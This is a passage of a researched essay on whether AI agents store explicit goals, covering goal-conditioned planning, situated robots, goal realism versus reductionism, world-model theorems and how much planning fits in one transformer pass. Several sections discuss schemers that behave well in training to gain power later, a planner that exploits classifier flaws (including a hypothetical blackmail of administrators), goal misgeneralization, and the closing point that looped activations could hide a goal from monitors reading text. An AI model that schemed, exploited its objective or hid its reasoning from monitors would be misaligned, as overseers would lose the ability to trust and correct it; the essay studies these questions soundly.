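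The evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects which alternatives are likely to be available at the second. People's first choices depend on those probabilities and on the later rewards, as they would if people simulated ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that people always finish deliberating about ends before they start thinking about means. It doesn't show that they repeat the whole simulation after they have decided. Bratman's main argument was that people often lack the resources to do so, and an intention would save little deliberation in a task with two quick choices. The proposal also allows the simulation to include options, which persist over many moves.

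### What the equivalence leaves out

The augmented state reproduces an agent's behaviour, but we can't tell from this how much computation the behaviour takes. On an open grid of 100 positions, the standard algorithm needs about 18 rounds for values to spread from one corner to the opposite one. Each round evaluates four moves at every position, so planning for one address takes about 7,200 calculations, and preparing for all 100 addresses takes about 720,000. If the robot will only make three deliveries, working out each one when it comes up takes far less computation.

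The equivalence also does not cover learning. A robot that fills in its table by trial and error learns nothing about an address it has never practised. A network that takes position and address as inputs may cope with new combinations, but how well it does so depends on how the address is written, even though any two descriptions that distinguish the same goals are interchangeable under the equivalence. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its distances from all other states. Two cells on either side of a long wall have nearly the same coordinates but very different distances from the rest of the grid. They prove that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy and can leave out irrelevant noise in the agent's observations. The full list of distances is impractical in a large world, so they trained a network to approximate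 it, which improved performance across 20 simulated tasks of robot movement and manipulation.

Finally, the construction treats the address the same way as the battery level or the time of day, so it doesn't identify which variable is the goal. If every variable counted as a goal, the claim that agents have goals would be trivial.

### Which variables are goals

A stored goal can be workably defined as a variable that specifies an outcome, lasts from one decision to the next, and passes the intervention test.

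To run the test on the courier robot, an engineer pauses it halfway to one address, replaces the stored address with another, changes nothing else and restarts it. The robot should go to the new address. One success is weak evidence, because the change might have triggered a memorised route that happened to end there. The engineer should therefore try many addresses and starting points, including combinations absent from training, and block the usual route to see whether the robot finds another. She should also make changes of similar size to other variables, because if those redirect the robot just as well, the address has no special role.

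| Variable | Specifies an outcome | Lasts between decisions | Changing it redirects the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in the courier's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address read afresh from the parcel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log of last week's deliveries | No | Yes | No |
| Low-battery signal that slows the motors | No | No | No |
| Number of the active option | Only together with the option's policy and stopping rule | Yes | Yes |
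| The cart's single bit | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The cart's bit is borderline because it can be read as either a fact or a goal. An address is easier to classify as a goal, since its 100 values correspond to 100 outcomes and an engineer can use it to send the robot somewhere new. The two seem to differ only in degree.

These conditions are easy to meet. The setting on a thermostat's dial meets all three, and so does the address in the 10,000-row table, although neither system searches or plans. A stricter definition could add conditions, such as a belief that the outcome hasn't happened yet. Under this definition, a variable can be both a stored goal and an ordinary part of the state, so the first two positions conflict less than they appear to. They still differ on whether a capable agent needs such a variable.

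### Goals that shape the state

Cognitive scientists have also objected that the construction starts with a set of states and adds the goal afterwards, whereas in people and animals the goal seems to affect what the states are.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) compare two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing in a slalom. The two see the same scene but represent it differently, consider different actions and find different outcomes rewarding. They review one experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same dots, and activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on the task. In another, people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, and activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful each object was for the current purpose.

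Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) extend the idea in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* by defining a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, and a state as a class of patterns that are equivalent under that goal. On this account, states can't be defined without a goal. Someone who only wants to get to the park can lump all the routes together. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass her café from those that don't.

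A defender of the augmented state can answer by starting with a set of states detailed enough for every goal the agent might have. The agent's representation is then a function of the pair (s, g), and its behaviour still fits an ordinary policy. The brain recordings are also compatible with this, because any network that takes a scene and a goal as inputs is likely to have internal activity that depends on both. Amir and colleagues support their theoretical framework with a review of other people's findings, but they don't offer an experiment that could decide between the two descriptions.

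This answer preserves the mathematics but requires a much larger set of states. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter for crossing a road and ten different ones matter for hailing a taxi. A set of states detailed enough for both has 2²⁰ members, or about a million, and pairing each state with each of the two goals doubles that. A pedestrian who attends only to what her current goal requires has to distinguish 1,024 situations for each goal, or 2,048 in all. For her, the goal is still a variable, but it also determines which other variables she tracks.

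An agent whose goal has just been overwritten may therefore need to look around before it can act on the new one, and the intervention test should allow time for this. Similarly, if the pedestrian has been watching the crossing signal and suddenly wants a taxi, she may not know which of the passing taxis were free.

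## The case that goals only describe behaviour

People who hold that goals only describe behaviour think an agent can act competently, and look as if it had a goal, with nothing inside it that specifies an outcome. Both positions so far assume, by contrast, that a pedestrian who wants a taxi has something in her head that specifies the taxi. Researchers first argued that agents don't need this in the 1980s, by building robots and programs that worked without stored goals. The idea has since come up again in arguments about what training puts into neural networks.

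### Robots without a central system

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) rejected the usual design for an intelligent machine, in which separate components build a description of the world, use it to decide what to do, and carry out the decision. He built his robots from "activity producers" that run in parallel, each with its own sensing and action. One might steer the robot away from nearby objects, another make it wander when nothing is in the way, and a third turn it towards open space. An observer would say that this robot was exploring the building, but no component contains that aim. Brooks reports that his robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

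Critics took him to be rejecting internal representations altogether. In a later reply, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he said that a robot could contain partial models of the world. He did reject explicit representations of goals within the machine.

This design works for wandering through offices because the robot can choose a sensible move from what it senses at each moment. It works less well for a courier that hears its delivery address only once, because the courier can't sense the address afterwards. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed with Brooks that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he argued that action determined by the present situation has limits, and that theories of perception, learning and control must include representations.

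### How Pengi chose its moves

Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays a video game called Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* explains the rules. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it and kill it if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can both kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block crushes whatever it hits.

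Pengi has the same design as Blockhead, Chapman's later block-stacking program, in which a central system moves visual markers. Anything without a marker is effectively invisible to the central system. To attack a bee, Pengi might mark the bee, mark a block in line with it, and check that the path between them is clear. If the penguin is already behind the block, it kicks. Otherwise it takes one step towards that spot and Pengi checks everything again. If the bee has moved out of line, the conditions for kicking no longer hold, and Pengi does something else. The program needs neither a stored sequence of moves nor a description of its goal, a dead bee, though an onlooker might say that the penguin had planned an ambush.

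The markers pick things out by their role in what the program is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick". Pengi doesn't need to track which bee is which, so the same circuitry deals with all of them. Agre later wrote that the visible structure in such systems' behaviour emerges from their interaction with their surroundings, without a plan causing it. He and Chapman claimed that people are continually deciding what to do now and that this comes before any planning ahead, though they didn't deny that people make plans.

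Pengi does without a stored plan, but it arguably has small, short-lived subgoals, which makes it weaker evidence against stored goals than it first appears. Like Blockhead, it has some memory in its markers, and Chapman objected when people called it reactive. If an engineer moved the marker for "the block I am about to kick" to another block, the penguin would presumably kick that one instead. The marker would then pass a version of the intervention test, although, like the number of an active option, it specifies an outcome only together with the rest of the program.

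Chapman also listed the best criticisms of Pengi. It works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't recognise some kinds of new situation. He attributed these faults to the program rather than the approach, and thought the ability to learn new skills might fix all three.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Neural networks learn their skills and nobody wires them by hand, so it is an open question whether they contain goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay for the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against treating goals as the explanation of a network's behaviour. They are responding to the worry that training will produce *schemers*, models that behave well during training only because this helps them to gain power later. One counting argument for this worry is that a huge variety of goals would lead a model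 to scheme, while only a few specific ones would make it behave well without scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks can't generalise. They cite networks that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Nearly all functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other sums, but the trained networks did well on sums they hadn't seen. A defender of the counting argument could answer that goals are different because they explain behaviour, and so are the right things to count. Belrose and Pope call the view behind this answer *goal realism*. It suggests a model that would pass the intervention test perfectly, with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains.

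They instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. An AI that became aware of itself might attribute goals to itself, but the behaviour would come before the attribution. This is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's position that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder.

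Belrose and Pope suggest that anyone who accepts reductionism in general should probably accept it about goals. A commenter objected that a reductionist can also reduce goals to internal mechanisms. The courier's stored address, for example, is just seven bits in its memory, but those bits direct the robot. Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they argue that a goal can't change unless the agent would behave differently in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals.

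That argument also counts against them, because what an agent would do in every possible situation can't change either unless its mechanism or surroundings change. By the same standard, mechanism is at least as basic as behaviour. Knowing an agent's mechanism also helps to predict what it will do in untested situations, which matters because nobody can observe it in every possible one.

Belrose and Pope have a better argument about how precise goals are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. In the frog's usual surroundings, small black dots are mostly flies, so frogs that aim at dots catch as many flies as frogs that aim at flies, and natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude that frogs have no goal that precise. Evolution only has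 to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks.

This seems right about precision, but an imprecise representation can still guide behaviour. If a frog's nervous system registers the position of a small dark object and aims the tongue there, the frog has an internal target, whether we call that target a fly or a dot.

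The same ambiguity limits what reductionists can predict. Belrose and Pope think an AI's goals are easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data. A reader of the essay brought up *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which an agent trained on a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, which supports the view that behaviour in training matters most. But before the fix, the training behaviour was consistent with both goals. Belrose and Pope accept that it is often unclear which learned pattern will dominate in a new kind of situation.

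### What a separate goal costs

Belrose and Pope also argue that goal slots are inefficient. Engineers generally get better results from training one network on a whole task than from combining reusable parts trained separately. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's explanation that an agent with a fully separate goal has to learn and keep information irrelevant to its current goal, in case another goal needs it. The agent also has to give up methods that exploit the structure of one task, and ready-made answers to problems that recur in that task.

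The courier example shows how much extra storage or computation a robot might need to handle many goals. Suppose irregular walls divide the courier's 10-by-10 grid, so the column-then-row rule no longer works. A robot that delivers to only one house needs a table with 100 rows, one for each position. A robot that accepts any address needs 10,000 rows, or else a map and time to search it. If all its parcels go to the same house, 99 per cent of the table is never used. Without the walls, the general rule is about as short as a rule for one house, so the extra storage or computation depends on how irregular the world is as well as on the number of goals.

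A network trained as a whole may still develop separate parts. As a commenter pointed out, evolution selected whole organisms, and they ended up very modular. Millidge's argument is also about *full* separation, where the agent could pursue any goal. Training might lead a network that regularly handles a hundred addresses to represent the address separately, even though the network couldn't pursue other kinds of goal.

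### An objective that doesn't determine the outcome

Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any ordinary sense. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model generates N plans for an operation and a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, it searches using an explicitly represented objective.

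When the system draws few proposals, its behaviour depends mostly on which plans the language model tends to write. When it draws a great many, it finds plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 exploits such a flaw and that the classifier rates it safer than any ordinary plan. A system that draws ten proposals will choose a plan like this about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 proposals this rises to 63 per cent, and with 5,000 to more than 99 per cent. With the same classifier, then, a hospital would usually carry out ordinary surgery if its system drew ten proposals and almost never operate if it drew 5,000.

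Belrose and Pope therefore compare the objective to evidence that shifts the language model's existing tendencies. They also doubt that more search would lead to blackmailing the administrators to cancel all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training on past medical plans would make it give such a scheme an extreme score. They accept that a real network's internal search probably wouldn't consist of one round of random proposals, but they expect it to have the same basic dynamics.

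The example is a good reason not to trust labels. An engineer who finds a component that estimates the odds of a lawsuit still doesn't know which outcomes the whole system will bring about. But the component does affect those outcomes, because replacing it with one that estimates cost would change which plans the system chooses. The planner also chooses once and never checks the results. A planner that detected when patients went untreated could correct some of its mistakes, though it would need some standard for what counts as a mistake.

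### Local heuristics and general competence

*Shard theory*, a hypothesis about how people and trained networks come to value things, gives a similar role to heuristics that depend on the situation. According to this theory, reward strengthens whatever internal computations led up to it, so an agent accumulates many separate influences on its decisions, called "shards", each active in situations like those that formed it. What looks like one stable goal may be the combined effect of several shards that are usually active together.

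Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* is the main target of Belrose and Pope's essay, mentions shard theory when discussing how much human behaviour works this way. Someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar and finds herself grabbing one. Unlike goal reductionism, shard theory makes a claim about mechanisms. A shard is an internal cause that may steer the agent towards an outcome such as eating a cookie. The theory therefore rejects a single goal slot but allows many local goals.

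Carlsmith calls an agent's goal-directedness *clean* if its goals separate neatly from the rest of its thinking, and *messy* if it emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. He admits he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and suspects humans are somewhere in the middle.

One of his examples is about two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's horror would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. If Bob had a clean goal slot, he could put "do this job well" into it and work just like Fred. But his compassion affects what he notices and how he moves as well as what he wants, so it isn't in one place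 where he could replace it.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that generally competent agents need more than local heuristics. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, and they often do a decent job on the first try. He infers that they have a reusable capacity for *instrumental reasoning*, or reasoning about how to achieve a given end, and he expects AIs that match people across many tasks to have one too. Heuristics are better for speed within a narrow range. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts could lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency markets.

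Carlsmith's argument is a strong reply to the idea that competence is just a collection of heuristics, because a capacity that works for many ends has to receive some specification of the current one. But that specification could come from outside each time, as an instruction does, and the agent could discard it afterwards. The argument therefore supports goal representations in general agents more than it supports persistent goal representations.

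### What general agents must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; also titled *General agents need world models*) proves a related claim about generality: the policy of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals encodes a *world model*, here an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a).

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the state. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that involves no randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences, such as "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable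 chance. It is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the estimate from an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.2 is off by at most about 0.07. This maximum error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the courier's grid has a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and an experimenter who doesn't know this lets the robot choose between two goals. One is to step left and then have the door open at most k times in the next ten attempts, and the other is to step right and then have it open more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. If k is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than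 six times, so the robot should step right. If k is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38 per cent, so it should step left. The experimenter sees the choice switch between 6 and 7 and infers that the door opens about seven times in ten.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about reliability. Even so, the recovered models had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

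Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who had proposed that the world is its own best model. The theorem counts against the hope that an agent could become fully general without learning how the world works. It is less of a problem for the robots Brooks built, which didn't have to accept arbitrary new tasks, and he had allowed partial models of the world. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the very next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

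*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to worlds they can't fully observe, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that in a world it can't fully observe, an agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by moving at random after its first choice, because there is no time limit, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. A penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, an optimal agent wouldn't always need to know how the world works.

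The claim that agents "contain" world models is also weaker than it may seem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing a good response to every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also does not show that the agent stores a goal. The experimenter supplies the goal, and the policy takes it as an input at every step, along with the full history, from which the agent can tell how many subgoals it has completed. An agent that reread its instructions before every action and kept no goal between decisions could therefore meet all the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two other kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model,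 and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

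## How much planning fits in a single pass

An agent that rereads its instructions before every action and keeps nothing else has to do all the planning for that action in one pass. If it can also see everything relevant about its situation, memory can help only by letting it spread that planning over several passes. So the case for storing anything depends on how much planning the agent can do in one pass.

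### Fixed time and growing searches

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* (2024), habryka and dxu, two users of the online forum LessWrong, discussed this problem for language models. They contrast evaluating a situation, which means running a fixed set of checks and stopping, with searching, which takes longer the further ahead it looks. A courier with four possible moves at each step has 1,024 sequences of five moves to consider, and more than a million sequences of ten. A large network may have enough layers to do some searching in a single pass, but the search has to stop at the last layer.

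Much of the dialogue is about training, in which a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the true text before it. The training text supplies the real next token whatever the model predicts, so training doesn't reward the model for choosing a token that would make later ones easier to get right. In the dialogue, habryka calls such a model a "1-token reasoner". A 100-token reasoner would choose its first 99 tokens partly to get the hundredth right. His example is a problem so long that its opening statement no longer fits in the text the model can process at once. The model would do better if it restated the problem every few thousand tokens, but it won't learn this by imitation unless the people who wrote its training text did the same.

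A commenter pointed out that this understates what training on text can do. When a model gets the hundredth token wrong, training also adjusts the computations at the first 99 positions, because the hundredth position uses their results. A model can therefore learn to prepare information for later positions, even though it doesn't learn to choose a word for its effect on later words.

Reinforcement learning has made two of the dialogue's premises outdated. The first was that nearly all of a model's feedback concerns the next token. Developers now also reward models for the final answer they reach after a chain of thought (CoT), so training can credit every token in the chain for what it leads to. habryka and dxu had mentioned this kind of training as a thought experiment. The second premise was that the models of the time would gain little from more time to think. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion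 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out. The limit on a single pass remains, because training changes a network's weights but not its number of layers.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer can combine information from every earlier position in the text. Theorists treat one pass as a circuit of fixed depth, whose number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰ and includes counting, multiplication and sorting.

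*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer can't solve any problem outside the complexity class TC⁰ in one pass, provided that the number of digits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Finding out whether one place can be reached from another through one-way doors is probably outside TC⁰, though the argument relies on a standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes. If so, a courier in a large enough building with one-way doors couldn't always tell in one pass whether it could get to the address.

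They then ask what a chain of thought adds. The answer depends on how fast the chain grows with the input.

| Growth of the chain | Rough length for a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 tokens | At most slightly more, and probably still not the one-way doors |
| Linear | 1,000 tokens | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input |
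| Quadratic | 1,000,000 tokens | Also the one-way doors |
| Any polynomial | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last three rows rely on a construction in which each written token simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. The transformer looks back through its own output to find what the machine last wrote at a given place on its tape. The construction needs an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which positions read one another, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

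These results all concern inputs that keep getting longer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that at any one length, a large enough circuit can be a table of all the answers. They therefore measured where the limit falls for small transformers they trained. The task was to follow an object with 60 possible orientations, such as a regular dodecahedron, through a list of rotations and name its final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If the usual conjecture holds, no network of fixed depth can do better than guessing once the list is long enough.

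Without a chain, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. A network can follow more rotations than it has layers because it can combine them in parallel. It can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those products, and so on, which reduces 128 rotations to one in seven rounds. With a chain that recorded the orientation after every rotation, four layers were enough for perfect accuracy on lists of up to 128 rotations, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60).

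Some models also received further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer. On lists of 32 rotations, these models were right 71 to 80 per cent of the time with their chains and less than 2 per cent without them. Training on whole chains had not enabled them to do the task in one pass.

Training can also fall well short of what a network's layers allow, so a model that fails in one pass has not necessarily reached the limit of its depth. On a different set of rotations, which a fixed-depth circuit can handle at any length, the networks without a chain got only a quarter of the longest lists right. When the chain recorded only some of the orientations, the networks did no better than guessing, even though a four-layer network with no chain could follow about 30 rotations.

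### Short rules, long policies

Following rotations involves no choices, but a similar gap can exist between the rules of an agent's world and the best policy for acting in it. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

The state is a number s, at least 0 and less than 1. At each step the agent either waits or pushes:

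wait: s' = 2s mod 1

push: s' = (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and each push reduces its reward by a small amount. H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, and the discount factor is γ = 1 − 1/H. With H = 4, a push adds 1/16 to the next state and reduces the reward by 0.21, and γ is 0.75.

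The best policy is easiest to see when s is written in binary. Doubling s moves its digits one place to the left and drops the first, and the agent gets a reward when the first digit is 1. A push changes the fourth digit of the next state, and that digit reaches the front three steps later. The fifth digit of the present state becomes the fourth digit of the next, so the agent should push exactly when the fifth digit is 0.

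Suppose s is 0.375, or 0.01100 in binary. The fifth digit is 0, so the agent should push. Pushing takes s to 0.1101 instead of 0.1100, and the extra 1 becomes the first digit four steps from now, when it is worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. That is more than the penalty for pushing. If s is 0.40625, or 0.01101, the fifth digit is already 1 and the agent should wait.

This policy switches between pushing and waiting every 1/32 as s increases, so it has 32 pieces. Each extra step of horizon doubles the number of pieces without lengthening the rules, and with H = 20 there are 2,097,152. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces must grow exponentially with H even for a policy that earns only 92 per cent of the best possible score. Their networks produce outputs made of straight segments, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need a width that also grows exponentially with H.

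Yet the policy can also be described in one line, as checking digit H + 1. An agent that can remember one number can follow it using a tiny network. It copies s into memory, doubles the copy H times while dropping any whole part, and pushes if the result is below one half. Starting from 0.375, the memory holds 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the agent pushes. Starting from 0.40625, it holds 0.8125, 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent waits. With H = 20, about twenty small passes replace two million pieces. The number in memory is an intermediate result that doesn't specify an outcome, and nothing in the agent represents the goal of reaching the upper half of the line.

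Searching k steps ahead also reduces the number of pieces needed in the agent's learned estimate of future reward by a factor of 2ᵏ. With H = 20 and k = 10, the estimate needs 2,048 pieces, but a simple search has to try 1,024 action sequences before each move.

This world is contrived, so Dong and colleagues also generated worlds at random, with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6 per cent of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of worlds. In one of these worlds, a standard method that learns to estimate the score of each action fell short of the best score even with 16,384 units in its network and a million practice runs. The function it had to learn had about 40,000 pieces, and a two-layer network of that size can represent at most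 16,385. Adding a three-step search brought the method close to the best score.

The researchers looked for the same gap in more realistic simulations, including a humanoid robot and a hand turning a cube, and didn't find it. In these simulations, a large enough network trained for long enough could match the best known performance without any search. Some policies are far more complex than the rules of their world, but nobody has shown that such policies are common in practice.

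Memory isn't always enough. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) built worlds around the switch puzzle that Jonsson and Backstrom had used to show that some universal plans must be large or slow. A network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the rules of these worlds, but computing the best policy is NP-complete, as hard as the puzzle itself. A chain of intermediate steps of polynomial length would not be enough either, unless the puzzle can be solved efficiently.

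In their second family of worlds, a shallow network can represent both the rules and the best policy, but it probably can't compute the value of a state. An agent can therefore pick the right action in one pass without being able to work out, in the same pass, how well things will go. So good decisions alone don't show that an agent first calculates a measure of success.

### How many layers a plan needs

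*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines how deep a network has to be to solve particular planning problems. The networks, which include transformers, take in a set of objects, the relations between them and a goal, and output the next action.

The main construction works backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is to have nothing on top of block B. The network finds that A is on B, so A has to move. A can't move until it is clear, so the network looks for whatever is on A, and continues up the stack until it finds a block it can lift. Each step back takes one or a few layers and passes a subgoal to the next, so a stack of ten blocks above B needs roughly ten steps back. The network doesn't keep the subgoals after it outputs an action, so it works them out again from the new state before the next action.

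These goal representations last for only part of a pass, so the agent needs no memory to use them. But an agent that stored them could skip most of the work at the next step and might manage with a shallower network.

Mao and colleagues analysed six standard problems and found that a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of objects in only one, Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. Blocks World and three transport and exploration problems need more layers as the number of objects grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the number of objects the network must consider jointly also grows. The researchers obtained these results by constructing networks that work, so shallower ones may exist for some problems. But deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, so even a chain of polynomial length probably can't do it.

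They also trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. One task was to route trucks between cities. A three-layer network succeeded every time with 10 cities, but only 30 per cent of the time with 30 cities and 23 per cent with 50. A network whose depth grew with the map, reaching 11 layers for 50 cities, succeeded every time.

For clearing a block, by contrast, three layers were enough for complete success even with 50 blocks, but the agent took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a network with eight layers. Three layers were enough because the agent can always drop loose blocks onto the table until it happens to uncover the right one. Every block it removes brings the task closer to completion, and the blocks on the table record this progress. An agent whose passes are too short to plan a good route may therefore still reach the outcome by a longer one, as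 long as it can recover from its mistakes. In the truck problem, some roads ran in only one direction, so the agent could not always recover from a wrong turn.

### What current models manage

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, was an early demonstration in chess that training can compress some of the results of a search into a single pass. It used a network to guide a search through possible continuations. During training, the search examined 800 positions before each move, and the network learned to predict which moves the search favored. A single pass could then estimate the result of an 800-position search. In their dialogue, habryka and dxu observe that adding an actual search still improved the program's moves, and that searching more than 800 positions improved them further. They expect the network to do something like looking ahead, though only inspecting its internal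 activations could confirm this.

Researchers can test a language model by asking a question that combines two facts and requiring an immediate answer. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A correct answer shows that the model took two steps in one pass only if it had not met the combination before. To address this, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. It reports that the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

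Newer models do better with familiar facts. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* (early 2026), Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4 managed 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every new model. A chain of three familiar facts is a short plan, yet Gemini 3 Pro, the best of these models, got most of the three-step questions wrong. More capable models have come out since.

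Mathematics problems allow a finer scale. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, published in late 2025, describes a test in which models answer easy problems immediately. Each model's score is its *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The main weakness is that no people were timed. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, a hard American school competition.

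Redwood Research later tracked horizons of this kind over successive models and a wider range of questions, and found that they doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the method at the evaluation organisation METR, had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which models could write out their reasoning. At these rates, horizons would become about 16 times as long over two years with written reasoning, and roughly four to eight times as long without it. Some of the questions test recall as well as reasoning, so the trend doesn't measure planning alone. It does suggest that models are improving at what they can do in a single pass, but more slowly than at what they can do by chaining passes together.

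He and colleagues made the same comparison in reverse, taking models that normally write chains of thought and replacing the finished chains with filler. They tested four open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of the problems, and the largest model solved the most.

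It is less clear that depth explains the loss. The same researchers described the rotation task in words to a group of open models. With its full chain of thought, the largest, Qwen3-32B, was right 62 per cent of the time on lists of four rotations. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3 per cent. But a two-layer network trained for the task could follow eight rotations in one pass, and the open models did equally badly on sets of rotations that one pass can handle however long the list. Presumably they either had enough layers but had not learned to use them this way, or were confused by having to answer without their usual reasoning.

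### What passes from one pass to the next

When a model writes a token and reads it back, its next pass has the same number of layers, but some of the work is already in its input. Some experimental models feed internal activations back into themselves instead of words, and He and colleagues show that the same limits apply. A constant number of these loops is still a shallow computation, but a number that grows with the problem can do what a growing chain of tokens does.

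Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the longest stretch of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that measure. In an ordinary transformer that writes its reasoning in plain language, this stretch is about as long as one pass. In a model that loops its activations, it could be many times longer, and anything the model carried through it, including a goal, would be hidden from anyone monitoring its text.

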